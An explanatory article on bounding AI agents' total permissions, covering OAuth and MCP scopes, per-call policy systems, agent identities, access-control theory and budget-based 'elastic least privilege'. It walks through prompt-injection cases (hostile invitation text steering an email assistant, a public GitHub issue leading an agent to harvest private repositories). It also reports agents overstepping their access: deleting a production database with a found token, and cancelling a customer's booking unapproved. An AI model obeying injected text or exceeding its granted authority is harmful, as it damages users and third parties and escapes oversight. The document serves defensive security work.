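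Short-lived tokens mainly protect against theft. The thieves who took Drift's tokens used them for at least ten days, which they couldn't have done if the tokens had expired after five minutes and couldn't be renewed. Auth0's product keeps the long-lived refresh token in a separate store and issues the agent a short-lived one for each task, so the agent needs that store to be available whenever it works. Short-lived tokens do little against the agent's own mistakes, which can happen in seconds, as one did at PocketOS.

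A company can also require an administrator to approve each application before employees connect it. That might have kept Context AI away from a Vercel work account. Some employees will use a private account while they wait for approval. The administrator usually approves an application and its scopes once, for many people and tasks, without seeing a request like Maya's. Administrators also have a lot to review. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

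### What MCP requires and what it leaves open

If Maya's assistant reaches her calendar through an MCP server, the protocol adds its own rules. Authorisation is optional in MCP, but for web servers that use it, the November 2025 specification builds on OAuth. The client must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. The server must also not pass the client's token on to the service behind it. These rules stop a token for the calendar server from also opening the mail server. A server can also refuse a call and name the missing scope, so that the client requests that scope only when a call needs it.

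The specification doesn't settle how finely a server divides its tools into scopes, so a server could follow every rule and still offer one scope for everything. It also doesn't settle whether Maya's request justifies a particular call. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) points out that MCP leaves policy enforcement and consent to the host, the application that runs the agent. Without limits from the host, a calendar server could use the broad access described earlier to read Maya's files.

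Developers can also get the details wrong. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports a fault in the official toolkit for writing MCP software in Python. Client programs didn't always check which login service a server directed them to, so a malicious server could collect an application's credentials. Cycode, the security firm that found the fault, showed that a thief could exchange those credentials for a token with all the application's permissions. New versions of the toolkit fix the fault, but for two kinds of connection that run without a person present, the fix works only if the developer also names the expected login service. Narrower grants would limit what such a thief could do.

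### Checking every call

At the time of the grant, nobody knows exactly what the agent will do. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue for deciding whether to allow an action at each tool call, when the operation, target and details are all visible. They propose checking both what authority the user passed on and where the content behind the action came from. For example, an email to Priya is legitimate if Maya asked for it, but suspicious if text in a meeting invitation prompted it.

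Researchers have built several systems that enforce limits at different points outside the model, so misleading the model is not enough to bypass them.

| System | Where it acts | What it would do in Maya's task |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Between the agent and its tools | Allow mail to Priya and block mail to anyone else |
| AgentBound | Around each MCP server | Keep the calendar server out of Maya's files |
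| AgenTRIM | On the list of tools the agent can use at each step | Withhold the mail tool while the agent reads the calendar |
| PAuth | At the service that receives the request | Have the mail service expect one message, to Priya |

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call the rules don't allow. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. For Maya, they would permit reading tomorrow's events and sending a message to Priya's address. If hostile text in an invitation leads the agent to try to send Maya's calendar to a stranger, the call fails because the rules don't allow that address.

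An assistant may need more access partway through a task. For example, an invitation may say that the agenda is in a shared document, which the assistant has to open to write a useful summary. Progent lets the language model propose new rules after each step. A separate program then uses formal logic to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they wouldn't, they take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval, and the company can have a person decide or set Progent to accept or refuse all such changes automatically. Unless the company chooses automatic acceptance, a model misled by hostile text can propose a dangerous rule but can't put it into force.

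Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks that include attacks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | Attacks that succeeded with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |

They report that agents stayed about as useful for ordinary tasks in both tests. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the rule changes needed approval. That would limit the prompt fatigue described earlier, but the remaining requests are the difficult ones. Maya would have to decide whether a document mentioned in an invitation is a real agenda or part of an attack, and the request would look the same in either case.

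As with auto mode, a determined attacker may still succeed even if the success rate on a fixed set of attacks is low. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 70 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, since a rule that blocks an address will block it every time.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three objections to Progent: hand-written rules are prone to error, hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules, and the system does not cover attacks that affect only what the agent writes. The approval step addresses the second objection. The third still applies in Maya's case because the rule for Priya's address accepts any text, so an invitation could lead the assistant to send Priya false information under Maya's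 name.

AgentBound guards against MCP servers that are themselves malicious or faulty. Each server gets a manifest, a list of the files, network addresses and secrets it may use, much like the permissions of an Android app. The server runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that enforces the list. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a Google Maps server that looks harmless but contains code to contact an unknown address instead of Google's. If the manifest lists only Google's address, the connection fails.

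In tests on several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. Bühler and colleagues didn't measure a success rate across a large set of attacks as Shi and colleagues did, so the two results aren't comparable. Writing the manifests is harder. Bühler's team generated them automatically from the servers' code and sent 96 to the developers for review. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. A manifest breaks the server if it omits a necessary address, and allows unneeded access if it lists too much.

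AgentBound can't stop misuse that stays within the manifest, as its designers acknowledge. Maya's mail server has to connect to her mail provider, and a message to a stranger takes the same route as a message to Priya. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* also notes that a sandbox limits damage but can't prevent prompt injection on its own.

AgenTRIM restricts the tools an agent can use at each step, according to Parkinson and colleagues. An assistant that has no mail tool while it reads invitations can't send mail, whatever the invitations contain. Hiding a tool is a blunter limit than checking a recipient, because the assistant eventually needs the mail tool, and the task stalls if the system withholds it too long.

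PAuth treats the user's request as permission for only the specific operations it implies, and requires each service to check that a call is one of them. This would protect Maya even if someone took over the program that runs her assistant. However, PAuth would be hard to adopt because every service would have to implement the check, which was also the obstacle to limiting IFTTT's tokens to a single rule.

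Attack tests also don't measure how much privilege a defence leaves open. A defence could score well by recognising the attacks in a benchmark while still letting the agent write to anyone. Parkinson and colleagues mention another project, Ajar, that measures this remaining privilege. Its measurement may be more useful than an attack score to someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox.

### A separate identity for the agent

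All these checks are easier to apply if the agent has its own identity. The company can then restrict or switch off Maya's assistant without locking Maya out. Microsoft argues that every agent needs its own identity, and compares it to the identification number that a manufacturer gives every car. Somebody has to create each identity, maintain it and remove it when the company stops using the agent.

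But a separate identity can gain permissions without anyone assigning them. Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access, lets companies define groups by rule. A rule might add every member's account to a staff group, which gives it licences, applications and shared files. Some agents have user accounts too. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes a test in which a plain rule for all member users also matched an agent's account. A company may have written such a rule years before it had any agents. An administrator can add a condition that excludes agents, although one version of that condition matches nobody and gives no warning.

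Agents in Entra can also inherit permissions from a blueprint, the template a company uses to create them. Semperis, a security company, explains that these permissions take effect when Entra issues the agent a token. An administrator who checks only the permissions assigned directly to Maya's assistant could therefore miss part of its access.

### Microsoft's permissions for each task

On 19 October 2026 Microsoft announced a system that would combine several of these controls (detailed in Abdo, 2026, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), a feature called Dynamic Permissions would limit an agent's authority to its assigned task and the time needed for it. The agent could never receive authority that the employee it works for lacks.

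Under this plan, Maya's assistant would start with little or no access. It would receive permission to read the meetings and send the summary, and lose both when it finished. A second feature, Dynamic Agent Risk, would keep assessing the assistant's activity, using signals from accounts, data, devices and networks. If the assistant read hostile text or began opening salary files, its risk would rise. A third feature, Dynamic Conditional Access, could then restrict it to reading, require a person's approval, or stop it.

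Customers could use only part of this by early December.

| Feature | Availability |
|---|---|
| Dynamic Permissions | A preview appeared in Entra on 17 November |
| Dynamic Agent Risk and Dynamic Conditional Access | Private preview in October, with wider release planned for Microsoft's November conference |
| Roles that an agent holds only for a limited time | Preview announced at the November conference |

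The October status comes from Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), which cites GeekWire. The new controls require either a Microsoft 365 E7 licence at $99 per user per month or an add-on plus another security product, so Digital Matters expects most small non-profits to go without them this year. The time-limited roles are part of an older Entra feature for human administrators that Microsoft extended to agents (Microsoft, 2026). In December, Microsoft listed a similar preview for roles within applications (Microsoft, 2026).

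Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, tested the first preview in a developer's account on the day it appeared. The screens are mainly for finding and removing excessive permissions in resources that an administrator has added to a catalogue. That is useful, but it is closer to cleaning up old access than to granting access for one task. Bradley found that many kinds of resource were unsupported. A group came back as "Not applicable", and some applications as "Unable to check". He expects hardly anyone to adopt the feature in its current form, because it adds another layer to an already complex system and probably requires an extra licence. The feature may already work better than it did in his test.

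Even if Microsoft delivers everything it announced, a risk score can change only after something has happened. Maya's assistant could send a message in a moment, and cutting off its access afterwards wouldn't unsend it. A false alarm could also remove the assistant's permission to send halfway through its task, so that Priya gets no summary and Maya may not know why.

The score also has to separate unusual work from wrong work. For example, Maya might ask for salary figures because one of tomorrow's meetings is about the budget. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Microsoft's view that security controls should judge whether an action fits the task's intent. Microsoft says this will require more insight into how models reach their decisions.

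### Ten narrow grants

Suppose Maya finds the summaries useful and gives her assistant nine more narrow permissions over the next few months. One lets it read messages from suppliers to track deliveries. It can still email Priya, who approves payments. Each permission has an obvious purpose and gives no more access than that purpose needs. But together, these two let a supplier influence what Priya reads under Maya's name. Progent would allow the email because it goes to the right person, and AgentBound would allow it because it goes through the right provider. Narrow scopes wouldn't help either, since the assistant uses both permissions as Maya intended.

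Narrow grants can also add up over time. Permission to read tomorrow's meetings exposes very little, but if Maya asks for a summary every working evening, the assistant will have read about 250 days of her calendar after a year. Even if every token expired within minutes, an assistant that keeps notes between sessions still has a record of whom she met and when. Revoking its calendar access wouldn't erase those notes.

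Dividing the work among several agents doesn't necessarily solve this. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that before deploying agents, companies should examine how the agents' permissions might combine. Bradley describes a setting in Microsoft's preview that prevents one identity from holding two incompatible roles, such as creating invoices and approving payments. A company could comply by giving each role to a different agent, but if the second agent approves whatever the first describes as genuine, a false invoice will still get paid.

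## Can an agent's total authority be bounded?

Maya's ten permissions are easy to list, but a bound on her assistant's total authority must also include what it can cause through other programs. For example, it can read other regions' invoices through the invoice server or get another agent to pay a false invoice.

Any count of what an assistant can reach also has to include what it could reach later. An assistant that can't reach the payment system today might reach it next week if it can influence a program that can pass access on to it. Computer scientists have asked since the 1970s whether anyone can rule this out in advance.

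### Why no test works for every system

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer's permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might use, such as a file, and each cell lists the row's rights over the column. A fixed set of commands can change the table. One command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

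A right leaks if some sequence of commands could put it in a cell that didn't have it before. Many leaks are harmless, since people share files on purpose. An analyst therefore leaves out trusted users and asks whether the others could spread the right further.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof uses Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build any such machine out of permissions. Each program in the table represents one square of the tape, and its rights over itself record the symbol written there. Another right marks the machine's position and current state, and each command carries out one step. The right that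 represents the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A test that could detect leaks in every system would therefore solve the Turing machine problem, which is impossible.

It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe. The result depends on programs being able to create new users or files without limit, because the tape has to keep growing. Real computers have finite memory, so an algorithm can always answer the question for them, but it may take impractically long.

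Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm that answers the question for simpler systems, in which each command makes only one change to the table. These systems are too limited for most uses, because a single command can't both create a file and record who owns it. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard the question is for these systems.

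A more useful exception is the take-grant model, which represents a system as a network of programs and files joined by links. A program with a "take" link to another can take any right the other holds, and a program with a "grant" link to another can pass on its own rights. Programs can also create new items and give up rights. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in 1976 that such a system can be checked in time proportional to its size.

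The check is fast because rights can spread only along take and grant links. A new item is linked only to the program that created it, so creating items can't join two unconnected parts of the network. An analyst can search for a path of the right kind between the agent and the payment system, and if there is none, the agent can never gain access. However, the four rules can't express many real policies, such as "nobody may approve an invoice they created".

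As with Miller and Shapiro's worst-case analysis, an administrator can use this method without predicting what the model will do, but needs a complete map of the links. Nobody had one in the smart-home example, where each platform showed only its own part of ChatGPT's route to the front door.

Even a complete map of rights can miss leaks of information. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop describes a user who is shown a document they have no authority to read. The user learns what it says without any transfer of rights. Bishop adds separate rules to trace these flows. One covers a program that can read from one place and write to another, as an assistant with access to a mailbox and a shared folder can.

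### The limit that most security tools lack

Combining information can also reveal something that none of the sources contains. Suppose an assistant is allowed to see only each department's total salary bill. If it compares the totals before and after one person leaves, it can work out that person's salary. Each request is allowed, so a control that checks requests one at a time would find nothing wrong.

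Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent's task should limit the total information the agent uses, in addition to the limits on each tool. They call this requirement "aggregation bounds" and rate how well ten families of security mechanism meet it. Eight families, including OAuth and sandboxes, don't address it. The other two partially address it: systems that control which information may influence which actions, and tokens that record an action's history. For each of the review's six other requirements, at least one family provides substantial coverage.

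The researchers also rate three ways of setting up agents, including an MCP server with OAuth and Amazon's Bedrock Agents. None of the three limits combined information. Two of the researchers assigned the mechanism ratings independently and initially disagreed on nine of the 70. The ratings cover only the literature they reviewed, so a company may have a suitable control that it hasn't published.

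The gap will be hard to close because tracking which sources went into an answer doesn't show what the answer reveals. But administrators can set cruder limits on an agent's total access.

A company can forbid certain combinations of permissions. Maya's company could rule that no assistant may read suppliers' messages, open confidential files and send mail outside the company in the same session. Meta's Rule of Two is a limit of this kind. It doesn't limit how much an assistant can access, so one that may read confidential files could read all of them.

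A budget limits how much access an assistant can get. Each permission uses up part of a limited allowance, and the assistant has to stop or ask when the allowance runs out. But a dangerous combination of permissions might still fit within the budget.

Administrators can also make access expire, which removes permissions that people have forgotten. But expiry doesn't stop an assistant from immediately requesting the same access again. The three limits address different weaknesses, so recent proposals combine them.

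### Access budgets for people

The idea of an access budget comes from intelligence agencies. In December 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, published a report on how agencies share secrets. JASON concluded that the existing system of classification and clearances "is broken" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2004).

JASON proposed judging the risk of each transaction instead of only the sensitivity of each document. In an example quoted by The Washington Times (2004), showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy. Under the proposal, people would spend tokens to get access. One token would cover the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day, and riskier access would require more tokens. JASON suggested renewing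 the tokens each year.

JASON's aim, quoted in Reason's *Open-Source National Security*, was to "maximize information flow" within an overall limit on acceptable risk. The Federation of American Scientists objected that JASON had not analysed the obstacles to such a change, or how the existing system served agencies' own interests.

Researchers developed the idea over the next decade. Designs from 2007 and 2008 let employees spend risk tokens on access that the ordinary rules would refuse. A 2010 design gave them a periodic budget for exceptional access. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) points out that these designs did little about employees who misused the permissions they already had.

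Hospitals are a particular concern because refusing access can delay treatment. Research on eight Norwegian hospitals found that 17% of all record accesses went through a mechanism for overriding refusals. About 74% of staff could use it, and there were too many overrides for anyone to monitor properly.

Salim and colleagues would also charge employees for ordinary access, with a base price for permissions that belong to their role and a higher price for others. Suppose a nurse has a budget of 200, and each record costs 1 on the nurse's own ward and 5 elsewhere. In an emergency, the nurse can open another ward's record without waiting for approval. But the budget covers at most 200 records, so nobody could use the account to copy the whole database.

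These designs require someone to decide how much of the budget each kind of access uses, and people might use up whatever remains just before the budget resets. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* reports that researchers had paid little attention to how large a budget should be. A budget that is too small interrupts necessary work, while one that is too large restricts almost nothing.

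Parkinson and colleagues argue that budgets may suit AI agents better than people, because software can compare prices at every step, which people would find tiring. But employees have a reason to save their budget, since running out may lead to an audit. That threat doesn't deter an agent, so another program has to enforce the limit.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed a system called elastic least privilege, which limits an agent's access through forbidden combinations of permissions, a budget and expiry. An agent starts with little access, can use its budget to get more during a task, and loses the extra access afterwards. A separate program, the issuer, controls the agent's credentials and enforces the limits. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses but can't change those amounts.

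Their example uses the GitHub user with 50 repositories from the earlier calculation.

| Part | Meaning | In the GitHub example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always has, free of charge | Reading issues in two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can receive unless the owner changes the policy | Reading and writing code in all 50 repositories, and proposing changes |
| Ceiling | What it may never have | Deletion, administrative changes, and all three Rule of Two properties together |
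| Lease | How long extra access can last before it expires | Up to 60 minutes to read or 20 to write |
| Budget | What it can spend on extra access | Up to 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute |

The price of a permission starts with a weight for how much it can change. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. A multiplier then raises the price as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

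s = 1/(1 − φ)

The Rule of Two forbids combining three properties in a session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Here φ (phi) is the share of these properties that the session already has. With none, φ is 0 and the multiplier is 1. With one, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. A third property would make the multiplier infinite, and the issuer refuses it whatever the budget.

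A property counts until the session ends, even if the agent gives up the access that created it. An agent that has read private code may still have that code in its context, so giving up that access doesn't make it safe for the agent to publish.

Repeated requests also add a surcharge. In the example, each earlier request adds 25% to the weight of a new permission, and this addition halves every 30 minutes. The cost per minute of all the agent's extra access is then:

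cost rate = s × the sum of (weight × surcharge factor)

The surcharge factor s is 1 for a first request. Because s applies to the whole sum, a new permission can raise the charge for existing ones. An agent therefore can't avoid the higher charge by assembling a risky combination in small steps.

### Fixing a build for 93 units

In the example, a user asks the agent to fix a failing build in one of their public repositories, meaning that the code no longer turns into a working program. The agent's baseline includes reading public issues, which strangers can write, so the session already has untrusted input and the multiplier is 1.5. Reading the code therefore uses 1.5 units a minute.

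Writing to a public repository adds the ability to communicate externally, which raises the multiplier to 3. The combined weight of reading and writing is 4, so having both uses 12 units a minute.

The agent first reads the code for six minutes to find the fault, which costs 9 units. It then requests write access. Because this is its second request, the surcharge raises the total price from 12 to about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later, it finishes the repair and gives up both permissions. The task costs about 93 units in total.

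| Plan | Minutes with write access | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Read first, add writing after 6 minutes, release both after 12 | 6 | 93 |
| Request both at the start, release them after 12 minutes | 12 | 144 |
| Request both at the start, keep them for 20 minutes | 20 | 240 |

Parkinson and colleagues compare the plans with the lowest and highest totals, and the middle plan's total can be calculated from the same weights. Releasing access on time lowers the total by 96 units, and reading first lowers it by another 51. Most of the reduction therefore comes from giving up access promptly, which an agent could do even if it couldn't tell in advance when it would need to write.

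Elastic least privilege is a proposal that has been tried in an illustrative simulation but not in the field. Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to make the system's behaviour visible, and they say it is an open question whether agents would respond to the prices. In the earlier label experiment, unenforced costs mostly just delayed agents' use of higher-privilege tools, though an enforced budget might work better.

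### The most an agent can hold in an hour

The budget does provide a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. It applies to exposure, which is the weight of the agent's extra access multiplied by the time it has that access. Over any period:

exposure ≤ starting budget + refill rate × time + approved top-ups

The limit holds because each unit of weight uses at least one budget unit a minute, and the agent can't use more than it has. If the agent starts with 600 units and receives no top-ups, its exposure over one hour can't exceed 600 + 5 × 60, or 900 unit-minutes. That would cover 15 read permissions for the whole hour.

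The agent could reach 900 only at the lowest price. Higher multipliers reduce the exposure the same budget can buy, even before any surcharge.

| Rule of Two properties in the session | Multiplier | Most exposure in an hour, in unit-minutes | Read permissions this would cover for the full hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 900 | 15 |
| One | 1.5 | 600 | 10 |
| Two | 3 | 300 | 5 |

In the GitHub example, the baseline already includes untrusted input, so the practical maximum is 600.

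The refill matters more over longer periods. Over 24 hours, the general limit is 600 + 5 × 1,440, or 7,800 unit-minutes, which allows an average weight of about 5.4. An agent that kept renewing its leases could hold about five extra read permissions of the lowest weight all day. The budget limits how much access the agent has at once, but doesn't ensure that it ever returns to the baseline.

Top-ups can weaken the limit further. If the agent runs out of budget, the issuer can ask the owner to approve more for particular permissions. An owner who approves nearly everything, as most Claude Code users do, would raise the limit whenever the agent reached it.

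The calculation doesn't include baseline access. If an agent keeps needing the same permission, the system can suggest that its owner add it to the baseline, where it is no longer counted. The owner must approve each addition. The system can also suggest removing baseline permissions that the agent doesn't use. Parkinson and colleagues would also check each new baseline against the ceiling. That check would catch forbidden combinations but not a gradual increase in ordinary access, so integration creep could continue.

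Any enforced budget would set a similar limit, as the 2013 hospital design did. The multiplier and surcharge only affect how much access the budget allows, and they may encourage the agent to choose less access.

### If a credential is missing from the count

These guarantees depend on four assumptions: every route to a resource goes through the issuer, the baseline doesn't exceed the ceiling, the labels are correct, and the issuer can withdraw access promptly. A program can check the baseline against the ceiling if the labels are correct. The other three assumptions are harder to ensure.

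Parkinson and colleagues consider the assumption about routes the most demanding. The Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found on a computer. If an issuer had been managing that agent's access but didn't know about the token, its records would have shown no extra access and added nothing to the agent's total. The invoice server could cause a similar error. The issuer might count one region toward the total for Maya's assistant while the server's own credential lets the assistant read them all.

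A company could start with services that already support narrow credentials. GitHub, for instance, can issue an application a token that expires after an hour and works only in named repositories. The system that issues these tokens could control them closely, but it would not account for an old personal token in a file on the user's laptop. The company would have to find and remove such credentials before it could be confident that it had counted all of the agent's authority.

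A wrong label can also set the price of a dangerous permission too low. In the build example, if someone forgets to label writing to the public repository as external communication, the price of reading and writing falls from 12 units a minute to 6. More seriously, writing there no longer counts towards the forbidden combination under the ceiling, so an agent that has read private code could publish it.

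Parkinson and colleagues suggest having a language model propose labels and a separate program check them against each tool's permissions and code. That might catch a tool that can secretly send data over the internet. It would help less with the heater that can open the windows by warming the room.

Slow revocation adds exposure beyond the limit. If an agent has access with a weight of 15 when its budget runs out, and the service takes five minutes to cancel the credentials, the agent can exceed its budget by 75 unit-minutes. In the build example, the agent gives up write access after six minutes, but if the service keeps accepting the token for an hour, the access lasts ten times as long as recorded in the budget. A request already under way may also finish after the issuer withdraws permission.

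### Why limited exposure can still cause serious harm

An agent with administrative access could delete a database in nine seconds, as the PocketOS agent did. At a weight of 9, nine seconds of that access uses only 1.35 unit-minutes, so an hourly limit of 900 would not prevent the deletion.

Harm depends on what the agent does with its access, and many harmful actions take almost no time. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the ceiling should forbid authority whose misuse can't be undone, or each use should require approval. In their GitHub example, the ceiling rules out deleting a repository.

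They also simulate an attack like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub. Misled by a public issue, the agent requests access to one private repository a minute. Each request uses more of the agent's budget than the last, and after eight repositories too little is left for a ninth. The issuer groups the remaining requests, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories from an agent that is supposed to be summarising issues. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the agent loses its access to all eight.

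The ceiling prevents the agent from publishing the code through GitHub. It blocks the first attempt. It also blocks a later one, made after the agent has lost access to the private repositories, because the session still counts as having sensitive data. The budget only reduces the number of repositories the agent can read. The agent has access to each of the eight for at least 11 minutes, which is probably long enough to copy their contents. If it could also send data through a channel the issuer didn't know about, it could leak all eight without exceeding its budget.

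The weights don't measure how sensitive the information is either. Reading a list of public issues and reading a plan for redundancies both have a weight of 1. Sensitive data raises the multiplier, but by the same amount for any file labelled sensitive. A budget based on possible damage would be closer to what an owner cares about. Salim and colleagues price a permission by the worst consequence of misusing it, but someone has to estimate those consequences. They note that a hospital may not be able to put a monetary value on failing to provide care.

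Strict limits can also prevent legitimate work. A developer might want the agent to read issues in a public repository and then move some private code there. The ceiling would block this unless the owner approved an exception, or a trusted process cleaned the code and passed it to a separate session. An attacker could also make the agent use up its budget, leaving it unable to do legitimate work until the budget refills.

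### More agents, more owners

An agent could escape its own limit if it could give each sub-agent a new budget. Ten sub-agents with separate budgets of 600 could together reach 9,000 unit-minutes in an hour. Under elastic least privilege, sub-agents share their parent's budget, so the group's total stays at 900. Sub-agents also inherit the session's properties, so a main agent that has read untrusted messages and confidential files can't get around the ceiling by asking a sub-agent to publish the result.

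This works only within a group of agents that the same issuer can trace to the same owner. Suppose Maya's assistant reads suppliers' messages and confidential budget files, then saves a summary in an internal folder. Her manager Priya has a separate agent that reads the folder and updates the company's public website. Maya's assistant has untrusted input and sensitive data, while Priya's agent has sensitive data and external communication. Both comply with the ceiling because each has only two of the three properties. But together they give a supplier a way to influence what appears on the website, and they could publish confidential figures there.

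No permission has passed from one agent to the other. Bishop has a rule for this arrangement, in which one program writes to a place that another can read. An analyst who had both agents' permissions on one map would find the connection by applying the rule. Bishop also works out how many active participants a leak would need, which could help the company decide which agents to separate.

The company could treat Maya's and Priya's agents as one group whenever they share a folder, and apply the ceiling to the group as a whole. That would close this route, but in an office where most people use the same few folders, nearly every agent would soon belong to one group. That group would have all three properties, and the ceiling would block routine work.

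If Priya worked for another company, neither side would have the full map. Surapani and colleagues find that when agents from different organisations work together, each side checks only its immediate partner, and withdrawing access on one side doesn't withdraw it on the other. Each company could enforce a limit of 900 unit-minutes on its own agent, but the combined 1,800 wouldn't measure what the two agents could do together, and neither company's issuer would have the records to work that out. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how agents with different owners should share or divide a budget.

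## Who is responsible for the sum of an agent's permissions?

Even inside one company, no single party sees everything an agent can reach. If Maya connects her assistant to her work mailbox, five parties have a say in its access.

| Who | What they decide | What they can see | What they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Which requests to approve | Her own connections, scattered over each service's settings | Her own grants |
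| Her employer | Which applications staff may connect to work accounts | Grants on those accounts, but not on private ones | Any grant on a work account |
| The connector's developer | Which scopes to request | How its own connector uses them | The tokens it holds |
| The mail provider | Which scopes exist and what the consent screen shows | Every application's access to its mail service | Any application's access to that service |
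| The assistant's maker | Which connectors to offer, and which are on by default | Every connection made through the assistant, but not everything a tool can reach with its own credentials | Any connector it offers |

One company may fill two of these roles, as when an assistant's maker builds its own connectors. The maker can usually see the assistant's combined permissions best. It could notice that the assistant reads suppliers' messages and can also write to Priya, but it probably doesn't know that Priya approves payments. The employer knows that, but may never have looked at the two connections together. The maker also has a commercial reason to encourage more connections.

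Responsibility is hard to assign even for one small task. In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, notes that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the assistant couldn't reverse it. The user wanted a class, the booking system evidently accepted the changes, and the customer who lost a place had no part in any of these decisions.

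### Lists and reviews

An organisation that wants to control an agent's total permissions first has to know what is connected. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises restricting who can enable connectors and keeping an inventory of those in use. The inventory also needs to link each agent to its grants, because a list of agents alone doesn't show which grants each one holds, and a list of grants may not show which agent uses them.

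Many companies also hold access reviews, in which a manager periodically confirms that each permission is still needed. If the reviews happen every three months, a permission that becomes unnecessary between them lasts another six or seven weeks on average. The thieves who took Drift's tokens used them for only about ten days.

Reviews also tend to consider one permission at a time. Okta reports that the average enterprise has 247 apps connected to its sign-in system. An agent with read and write access to all of them would have 60,762 possible routes between services (247 × 246). No agent is likely to have that much access, but even 25 apps would give a reviewer 600 routes to consider. A reviewer would do better to look for a few dangerous combinations, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

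### The JPMorgan letter and Okta's practice

In April 2025, a few months before the Drift thefts, the security chief of JPMorganChase asked the bank's software suppliers to change how their products connect. *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) argues that companies used to keep outside services well away from their internal systems, and that OAuth connections have removed much of this separation. Opet's example is an AI calendar service with read-only access to corporate email. The service saves time, but anyone who breaks into it can read confidential messages.

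Opet reports that the bank's suppliers had several security incidents over three years, and that the bank had to cut off some of those suppliers. He also objects to suppliers' own suppliers, whose access customers can't easily see. He asks for secure settings by default and better ways to authorise connections, and urges other companies to reject the current integration models until suppliers offer better ones.

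A bank of JPMorgan's size can expect suppliers to listen to such a demand, but a small firm would probably have to accept the product as it is or go without. Some of the alternatives Opet mentions, such as running the supplier's software on the customer's own systems, would limit the damage from a break-in at the supplier. They would do less about an assistant that works as its maker intended but combines its permissions badly.

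Okta's security team read the letter and described its own controls. In *Controlling Cross-App Data Sprawl in Google Workspace*, Grechko, Hennessey and Clinton explain that Okta blocks employees by default from connecting new applications to their Google Workspace accounts. An employee who tries sees instructions for requesting a review and must give a business reason. Reviewers check the reason, whether Okta has approved the vendor, and whether the requested access suits the purpose. They often approve an application only after someone has narrowed its access and set up a service account to manage the connection. Each approved application has an owner, and Okta monitors the application's activity.

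The team has blocked thousands of attempts, but that number doesn't show how many attacks the policy prevented. The vast majority involved scripts that Okta's own employees had written to extend Google Sheets or Calendar. The blocked attempts were therefore mostly ordinary work that had to wait for a review, and Okta says it tries to make approval easy for this reason.

Grechko and colleagues acknowledge that the policy works only because Google built the necessary controls and Okta pays for them. Few companies could configure more than 200 apps separately, even if every app offered such controls, so Grechko and colleagues want a company's security chief to manage connections between apps through one central identity system. Okta, which sells identity systems, has proposed a method called Cross-App Access to do this. A central system would at least put many of an agent's grants in one place,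 where someone could review them together, though it would still miss a token in a file or a personal account.

### What official guidance asks for

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint advice on agents on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant connected to an employee's whole mailbox would probably go against both recommendations.

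The agencies describe an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at installation. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

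To prevent this, the agencies recommend checking permissions at every request, logging changes in privilege, and keeping a registry of agents and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. The system should refuse any agent missing from the registry. Human designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

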